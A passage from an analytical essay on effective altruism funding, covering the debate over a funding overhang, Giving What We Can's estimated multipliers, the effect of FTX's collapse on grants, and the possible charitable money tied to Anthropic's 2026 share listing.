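The evidence that giving draws people into the movement is weak. Lewars cited a survey in which 35% of respondents named GiveWell as important for their involvement and 21% named Giving What We Can. He took this to show that giving deepens people's commitment. A commenter, Mauricio, replied that the survey question was about getting involved, not getting *more* involved, so these organisations might only have introduced people who then stayed for other reasons. He was also not convinced that sacrifice strengthens commitment, since people might find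 it annoying. Lewars agreed that the survey could not show whether donors were less likely to drop out. He pointed instead to the movement's longest-standing members, nearly all of whom give, but people who stay for a decade may give because they are already committed.

Another argument for giving is that almost everyone can do it, unlike a job in AI safety. That is clearly true for a pharmacist with a mortgage who doesn't want to retrain. But a commenter called Bridges, who had been a low-income student, left the movement for several years because a university group's giving programme seemed naive about being poor. Longtermism and careers advice brought Bridges back. Mauricio added that students often have little or no income, and that when a talk on AI safety ends with an appeal for both careers and donations, each gets about half the audience's attention.

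By the end of the exchange, Lewars was asking for much less than the title of his piece suggests. He expected most student groups to keep prioritising other activities, and said he would be delighted if each added one session on giving per semester. Mauricio suggested that groups try different programmes and compare the results, which would have produced better evidence than either of them had, and Lewars liked the idea.

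Part of the argument was about respect. One reader of Todd's November post thought that newcomers were really asking whether other members would like them if they focused on donating, and that the answer had gone from "yeah, definitely" in the early days to something closer to "not really" by 2021. Michael Plant, the director of the Happier Lives Institute, thought it would be bad if people who gave 10% of their salary felt looked down on at events for not having an "EA job". Townsend agreed and admitted that he had helped spread the idea that direct work was overwhelmingly better.

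The argument for a broad base of support is stronger. Lewars pointed out that Moskovitz's wealth had fallen by about $10 billion since July 2021 while FTX's valuation had risen. He estimated that these changes had taken around $5 billion from causes that help people and animals alive now and added around $9 billion to longtermism, for reasons unrelated to either cause area. Townsend noted that a large donor can replace a small donor's money but not the number of people who support an organisation. Giving What We Can had agreed with Open Philanthropy to cap the share of its own funding that came from any one donor.

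*A robust earning to give ecosystem is better for EA* compares the donors of two organisations where its author worked. The first, Utility Farm, was small, with about 50 supporters, none of whom dominated its income. Losing the largest would have been "a major disappointment, but not a financial catastrophe", and raising money took a few dozen emails and calls. The author later moved to an organisation with about 100 times the revenue but not many more donors.

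But Todd observed that small donors diversify an organisation's funding only when they choose their grants independently of the large funders. Shulman's advice to trust Open Philanthropy and top up its grantees may well be the best way to use a given $1,000, but a donor who follows it gives up some of that independence and will tend to drop a charity for the same reasons Open Philanthropy does.

### What charities and grantmakers reported

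Lewars referred readers to Joey Savoie of Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start new charities. On 12 February, Savoie had objected to general statements about whether effective altruism had a funding gap. He made a table that rated the money available to organisations of each size in each cause, along with the number of funders who had independent views.

Young global poverty charities fared badly, although the cause as a whole was well funded. GiveWell typically looked for charities that could use $10 million a year or more, because evaluating ten charities that can each use $1 million takes ten times as long as evaluating one that can use $10 million. That is sensible for GiveWell, but other donors may assume that it would already have funded anything good, so a small charity can go unfunded simply because of its size. Animal welfare had far less money in total, but a fund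 for smaller projects could support a new group until it was big enough for Open Philanthropy. Among the charities Savoie helped to start, his largest successes were in global poverty, but many more poverty charities than animal charities struggled early on.

Poverty charities could approach a fair number of funders with independent views, while a large animal charity had few backers and might be in serious trouble if it fell out with one. Savoie thought that ten funders with $1 million each would make different choices from one funder with $10 million, even if they all shared the same principles.

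The ratings were Savoie's own estimates. A little over half a dozen people, many of them funders and the rest heads of charities, reviewed them and suggested changes. Savoie expected errors and said the table showed roughly what a new charity with moderately good connections would know. Some readers could not tell whether "limited" meant little money in absolute terms or little compared with demand. Savoie also had an interest in the result, since his organisation launches the kind of charity he found to be short of money. His account of why GiveWell passes over small charities is more convincing than any single rating in the table.

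One of several commenters close to the funders said that the ratings for biological risks looked very wrong, because all the main longtermist funders were keen to support such work and lacked only good proposals. When another commenter suspected that funders must be missing some good projects, the first replied that this was unlikely because funders had been so generous lately. The Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund, which pays for work to build the movement, had been accepting a large share of applications, but the FTX Future Fund's open call was far more selective.

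Another commenter argued that a gap simple enough to put in a table would not last, because a large funder would notice it and fill it. Open Philanthropy, for example, used to fund mainly larger organisations but was now making many more grants to individuals and small groups. The commenter later added that this was "definitely no longer the case", because large funders had stopped comparing opportunities so thoroughly and gaps had become much harder to close.

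Peter Wildeford, who helped run the EA Infrastructure Fund, offered money in a comment on Lewars's post and asked any organisation running on a very small budget to email him. This is some evidence that funders would fill gaps once they knew about them, but did not know about all of them. Wildeford still agreed with Lewars that having so few funders, and so few people deciding where the money went, was a problem.

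The clearest complaint from a charity came in the comments on *Despite billions of extra funding* in November 2021. Someone from a small organisation wrote that talk of "loads of money" had led people to assume that everything in the movement was fully funded, so potential donors thought they weren't needed and raising money became harder. The commenter added that fully funded organisations, which were more or less only those Open Philanthropy supported, had not suffered at all. The comment gives no figures, and fundraisers have reason to say they need more. But it describes how a widely shared belief in an overhang can itself leave small charities short, which estimates of total wealth could not have revealed.

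### Freeman and the meaning of "constrained"

In September 2022 Luke Freeman, the head of Giving What We Can, was frustrated enough to write a poem, *We're still (extremely) funding constrained* (Freeman, 2022). In the postscript, he asked readers to keep three points in mind together: available funding had grown tenfold in a decade, nobody should let fear of not getting a grant stop them from trying something ambitious, and most of the movement's work was still extremely short of money. GiveWell could not fully fund its top charities, and GiveDirectly could use far more money than it was receiving. A rejected grant applicant might have fallen just below a funder's bar, and a rejected job candidate might have been hired if the employer had had more money.

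Freeman and Todd disagreed less than the titles of their pieces suggest. Freeman compared the money with the world's problems, for which no plausible sum would be enough, while Todd compared it with the people and projects ready to use it. Money can grow faster than the supply of good longtermist researchers while another $5,000 still saves a life. GiveWell's position had also changed during the year. At the end of 2021, it had expected to raise more than it could spend well.

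One of Freeman's readers, Yonatan, thought that people choosing between direct work and earning to give should ask particular organisations whether they would prefer the hire or the money, rather than ask what the whole movement lacked. Freeman agreed, but warned that an organisation might not know or might give the polite answer. He thought that an organisation's decision not to hire someone was sometimes a sign that it valued the money more. Another reader objected to treating the two as alternatives, since most people in direct work could also give something. Yonatan replied that many of them were poorly paid, and that nearly all of a person's impact probably comes from either their work or their donations.

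### Giving What We Can's own results

Giving What We Can exists to raise donations, so its arguments for donating should be discounted somewhat. The 2022 strategy that defended small gifts ended with an appeal for $1.45 million for the organisation. But it also listed ways the organisation's work might do harm, such as drawing members away from direct work or failing to justify its costs. That list and Townsend's concession about careers make the organisation's claims more credible than a plain appeal would be.

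In its evaluation of 2020 to 2022, Giving What We Can estimated that it had generated $62 million of value for effective charities, or about $30 for each dollar it spent (a multiplier of 30). These figures imply that it spent about $2.1 million over the three years. Any such estimate depends on a guess about what donors would have given anyway, which nobody can observe and the donors themselves may not know.

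The evaluation also found that fewer than 1% of the donors had given about half the money. So even an organisation devoted to ordinary givers relies heavily on a few large ones, and if some of those would have given the same amount without it, the multiplier drops sharply. When asked about this, Giving What We Can said that its large donors' gifts surged in 2021 and fell steeply in 2022 and 2023, while the wider membership kept giving steadily. That supports the claim that many small donors provide a more stable income, but it doesn't show how much of that money would have been given without the organisation.

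At least one grantmaker who discussed the EA Infrastructure Fund's grants was unenthusiastic about promoting effective giving, which he expected would mostly lead people to give to relatively poor opportunities. He was still willing to pay for fundraising with a good enough multiplier, because he would rather the movement had twice as much money.

Giving What We Can is aiming for a multiplier of 6 in 2026, a fifth of its earlier estimate of 30. That estimate was an average over a period that began when the organisation was very small, and the sum it asked for in March 2022 was about 70% of what the evaluation implies it spent in the whole three-year period. A larger staff has to find donors who are harder to persuade, so a lower multiplier is not surprising. If the target is realistic, a dollar given to Giving What We Can still does more than a dollar given directly to the charities it recommends,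 but there is much less room for error in estimating what people would have given anyway.

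## The collapse of FTX as a test, and the funding record since

People on both sides of the argument had warned that the money might not last. In his July 2021 article for 80,000 Hours, Todd wrote that FTX could easily lose 80% of its value if the market crashed or a competitor displaced it. He guessed that FTX shares and the cryptocurrency Ethereum were about five times as risky as Facebook shares, so they made up most of the risk in the movement's holdings even though Moskovitz's fortune was bigger. In February 2022, Townsend described the situation as a huge bet on crypto. Three months later, MacAskill acknowledged in *EA and the current funding situation* that funding could shrink if FTX crashed.

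A reader of the Forum version of the 80,000 Hours article worried that people would remember the headline total, forget the caveats, and make choices that only made sense if the money arrived. Todd agreed that this was worth thinking about, but also worried about people not being ambitious enough. Most of the movement's organisations were designed to spend tens of millions of dollars a year at most, and he wanted projects that could spend over $100 million.

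Falling markets had already reduced the total before FTX failed. Open Philanthropy said in spring 2022 that its assets were down about 40%. By the end of July, according to *Monthly Overload of EA* (2022), GiveWell no longer expected to have enough money for all the cost-effective opportunities it would find. Moskovitz's personal fortune fell from $21 billion in November 2021 to $12 billion a year later, according to Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried’s Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* (2022). (The article calls this a 59% fall, but its own figures give 43%.)

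### November 2022

FTX's customers tried to withdraw billions of dollars in early November 2022, and the exchange filed for bankruptcy within days. Bankman-Fried lost nearly all of his fortune and was later sentenced to 25 years in prison for fraud. The Future Fund's leaders, including MacAskill, resigned. In a message to grantees quoted by Fortune (2022), they wrote that there were probably "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor".

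People who had planned around a promised grant had no income, and the bankruptcy estate might demand money back from those who had already been paid. Our World in Data, a research website, avoided both problems because its trustees had turned down the fund's offer after doing their own checks, its founder Max Roser told Fortune (2022).

Todd had warned about the right company but understated the danger. An 80% fall would have left the FTX team with $3.3 billion to give away, enough to keep the Future Fund going for years. The fraud left almost nothing and damaged the reputation of a movement that had held up Bankman-Fried as its great success.

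### The overhang without FTX

Todd's model of the overhang compared a 2% annual draw on the movement's capital with a wage bill of $225 million. Removing the FTX team's $16.5 billion from his round figure of $50 billion cuts the surplus from $775 million a year to $445 million. The last row of the table also allows for the fall in Moskovitz's wealth by replacing Todd's $22.5 billion with about $15 billion, the sum of Moskovitz's $12 billion fortune and the roughly $3 billion that Todd said was already in foundations.

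| Capital assumed | Total ($ billion) | 2% draw ($ million a year) | Surplus after wages ($ million a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd's figure for 2021 | 50 | 1,000 | 775 |
| Without FTX | 33.5 | 670 | 445 |
| Without FTX, and with Moskovitz and Tuna at $15 billion | 26 | 520 | 295 |

The surplus would disappear only if capital fell to $11.25 billion. By this calculation, Todd's forecast that the overhang would last at least another five years still held after almost half the money was lost. But grants did not remain plentiful after the end of 2022, even though the model implied they would.

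The model went wrong because it treats wealth as income. Before a fortune can pay for anything, its owner must be able to sell it, choose to give away some of the proceeds that year, and employ people who can find good projects. Bankman-Fried told the *New York Times* in October 2022 that he was not liquid enough to set up an endowment. *Some data on the stock of EA™ funding* (NunoSempere, 2022) cites a Forbes estimate that his foundation had given $160 million by September, while Inside Philanthropy attributed $190 million to the Future Fund. Either sum is about 1% of the FTX team's supposed $16.5 billion. Yet FTX had been expected to supply up to 40% of that year's longtermist grants, so the first harm to charities came from losing that 1%.

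Open Philanthropy still had billions of dollars, but it did not replace the lost funding. On 10 November its co-chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, paused most new longtermist commitments, at first for about a month. He said the organisation would raise its funding bar, partly because its own capital had shrunk. Open Philanthropy ended the pause in January 2023, with the higher bar in place. NunoSempere was unsure whether its staff could evaluate another $100 million of grants a year, or whether it would choose to hire enough people to do so. His charts showed little relation between Moskovitz's wealth and Open Philanthropy's annual grants, though a commenter thought the same charts showed the two tracking each other fairly well except in 2018.

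### The shortages of 2023

In June 2023, Luke Freeman wrote that the funding bar was much higher than a year earlier and that more high-impact projects were missing out (Freeman (2023), in *We can all help solve funding constraints. What stops us?*). Meta's shares had recovered to about three-quarters of their peak by then, which suggests that wealth is not a good guide to how easily charities can get funding.

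AI safety, where Todd had seen one of the clearest overhangs, was now short of money too. In July the researcher John Wentworth published a post called *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*. In August the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund appealed to the public for donations, and Open Philanthropy offered to add $2 for every $1 that other people gave, up to $3.5 million for each fund. A fund that raised $1.75 million from other donors would therefore receive $5.25 million in total, nearly four times what the Long-Term Future Fund spent in 2020.

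With a match like this, a $1,000 gift sends $3,000 to charity, but how much good the gift does depends on what Open Philanthropy would otherwise have done with its $2,000. If that money would have gone to grants that were nearly as good, the donor has mostly moved it from one useful project to another, and the gift does little more than $1,000 of good. GiveWell had rejected matching in 2015 because it would let other donors steer Good Ventures' money, but that was an advantage to anyone worried that too few people were making the decisions.

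Todd's theory of small donations describes the change between 2021 and 2023 better than the word "overhang" does. When large donors lose money, they fund fewer of the projects on their list, which leaves better ones for small donors. On Todd's logarithmic curve, a fall in total funding from $50 billion to $26 billion nearly doubles the value of the next dollar. That is a substantial change for someone choosing between a donation and a career. This increase doesn't show that small gifts were nearly worthless in 2021, since they could have done a lot of good even at about half the later value.

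### Depending on a few donors

Before the collapse, people had mostly argued about what one more dollar would achieve. In *What might FTX mean for effective giving and EA funding*, published on 15 November 2022, Lewars wrote about the movement's dependence on a few fortunes. The movement's two main funders relied on the value of two or three volatile assets. Plenty of people had known this, he wrote, but it had hardly affected their forecasts.

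He wanted the movement to fund organisations that recruit ordinary donors, such as his own, but also, even so soon after the bankruptcy, to look for more very rich ones. He thought that even charities that try to live on small gifts usually get most of their money from a few people. Asking existing billionaires to diversify their investments would not solve the problem. If the FTX founders had tried to sell a large part of their company, they might have crashed its price, and being told to sell might have put them off donating at all. He thought it was more practical to find additional large donors whose wealth came from different sources.

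Lewars also wanted the movement to treat people who earn to give with more respect. Several had told him at a London conference in 2021 that they felt completely undervalued. One, who sat on the boards of several of the movement's organisations, had at first been refused a place. Lewars was reporting only a few conversations, and his job was to recruit donors, but the accounts match what Plant and Townsend had said about status earlier that year.

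On 12 May 2023, 80,000 Hours published changes to its advice in response to the collapse. It linked to them at the top of Todd's 2021 article and again above the passage on earning to give.

Freeman gave the fullest account of how the movement had come to neglect giving, which he called an "own goal". In 2016 Giving What We Can merged into the Centre for Effective Altruism, an organisation that builds the movement, and closed its local chapters. The growth rate of pledges dropped significantly in 2017 and kept falling each year until 2020. When Freeman joined Giving What We Can in 2020, he found that introductory materials often missed obvious opportunities to mention giving that some earlier versions had taken. In 2021, people began to say "overfunded" instead of "funding overhang".

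Freeman accepted that many of the changes had been rational and that a few donors would always supply a large share of the money. He did not claim that giving mattered more than other ways of helping. But he thought the movement was raising far less than it would have with a different culture, though he offered no estimate of how much less. The slowdown in pledges is consistent with his view, but one would also expect a slowdown when an organisation shuts its chapters, whatever people think about an overhang.

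Small donors would have found it hard to replace FTX's funding. Freeman recalled that a tenth of his income in his first stable job came to $5,000. At $5,000 each, it would have taken 38,000 donors to match the Future Fund's $190 million, more than five times the number who had taken the 10% Pledge by March 2022. That assumes they gave everything to longtermist causes, but only 14% of pledgers' donations went to global catastrophic risks in 2025. At that share, it would have taken about 270,000 donors. Inside Philanthropy wanted longtermists to persuade a broader range of donors but doubted they would get far, because it considered the philosophy too conjectural to appeal to most people.

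The collapse was strong evidence that relying on two fortunes was dangerous, but it did little to show that thousands of small donors were a realistic alternative. Small donors could, however, keep some organisations running while larger funders paused or changed their minds. One commenter on Lewars's post suggested a public list of projects that had lost FTX money, so that individuals could rescue the ones they understood. But the commenter also worried that the list would expose applicants to awkward public decisions, and that most small donors would do better to follow experienced grantmakers.

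A large funder can also leave without losing any money. In 2024 Good Ventures withdrew from several areas that Open Philanthropy had supported. It wanted to choose which controversies it took on, and had not concluded that the work deserved less funding. Moskovitz said he favoured other people paying for the work, and would prefer that someone who felt strongly about it take over. A charity in one of those areas needed donors who did not follow Good Ventures' lead, the kind of independence Savoie had looked for in his table of funding gaps.

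### Anthropic and the return of the overhang

By December 2025, people on the Forum were expecting another large influx of money, this time from the staff of Anthropic. Bankman-Fried and other FTX employees had led a $580 million investment round in the company, as NunoSempere noted. The new discussion returned to concerns from spring 2022, when members had complained that easy grants were attracting people who only pretended to share the movement's aims. The collapse of FTX had ended the earlier discussion before anyone worked out what to do about the problem.

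Some participants were more concerned about conflicts of interest. Many of the new donors would own shares in an AI company while funding work on the dangers of AI. A charity hoping for their money might avoid supporting a pause in AI development, for example, even if nobody asked it to keep quiet. One proposal was for organisations to disclose how much of their funding came from people with a large stake in the industry. These conflicts give small donors outside the industry a role that depends little on how much they give, because a group that criticises AI companies can accept $1,000 from a teacher without anyone wondering whether the money has influenced it.

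Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) described several separate promises, all in shares. The table values them at the listing price.

| Source | Value at $83 a share ($ billion) | What has to happen before charities get it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | 70 | The company has to start distributing the money, and has announced no timetable |
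| Shares pledged by employees | 20 | Most holders must wait up to 180 days to sell |
| Company match of employees' pledges | 46 | Donors who use donor-advised funds, which hold money for later giving, face no annual payout requirement |
| Founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | 112 | The founders must wait up to 365 days to sell most of their shares, and have not settled on recipients |

The figures for employees and the match are TechCrunch's estimates. In its filing, Anthropic describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so the founders are not obliged to give. In late October, Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, used the latest private share price to value the founders' pledge at about $79 billion. Less than a month later, its value was $112 billion. But between 19 and 23 November, falling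 prices reduced the estimated value of everything in the table except the founders' pledge from $156 billion to $144 billion. That $12 billion drop is nearly three-quarters of what Todd had expected the FTX team to give in total.

Little of this money would count yet as committed funds in Todd's sense, because nobody knows how much will go to effective altruist causes. The Public Benefit Fund may give to charities or pay particular groups of people directly, and it may help workers affected by AI. If a tenth of the founders' $112 billion went to the movement's causes, that would be $11.2 billion, about two-thirds of FTX's supposed contribution. The sums already granted are far smaller. Separately from the fund, Anthropic has promised $50 million for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area through 2027, and the first $500,000 went to recipients including a food bank and a winter shelter.

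*Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that charities are preparing for the money without relying on it. GiveDirectly has spent months looking for obstacles to rapid growth. Its recipients need mobile phones to receive transfers, so it has raised investment to build up a supply of phones. Kumar Garg, whose organisation Renaissance Philanthropy matches funders with scientific projects, said that deploying philanthropic money was hard and did not happen automatically. Todd made the same point about longtermist money in 2021, though it applies much less to GiveDirectly.

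Coefficient Giving has already started spending in anticipation, with its $1 billion allocation to GiveWell's recommendations in 2026. That is more than twice what Todd estimated the whole movement gave in a year. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July that it might grow a lot, but he did not expect it to be overwhelmingly dominant. He said there was plenty of room for other organisations. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs Wild Animal Initiative, a charity that funds research on the welfare of wild animals, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. He expected midsize donors to play an outsize role.

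Anthropic's staff could make the movement's funding less concentrated in one respect. The company has about 5,300 employees, and Canelakes reported that about half take part in its donation programme. That could mean more than 2,500 people choosing where to give, whereas a handful of people ran the Future Fund. But until they sell their shares, a bad year for Anthropic would reduce what they can all give. A nurse who pledges a tenth of their salary has far less to give, but that money doesn't depend on Anthropic's share price.
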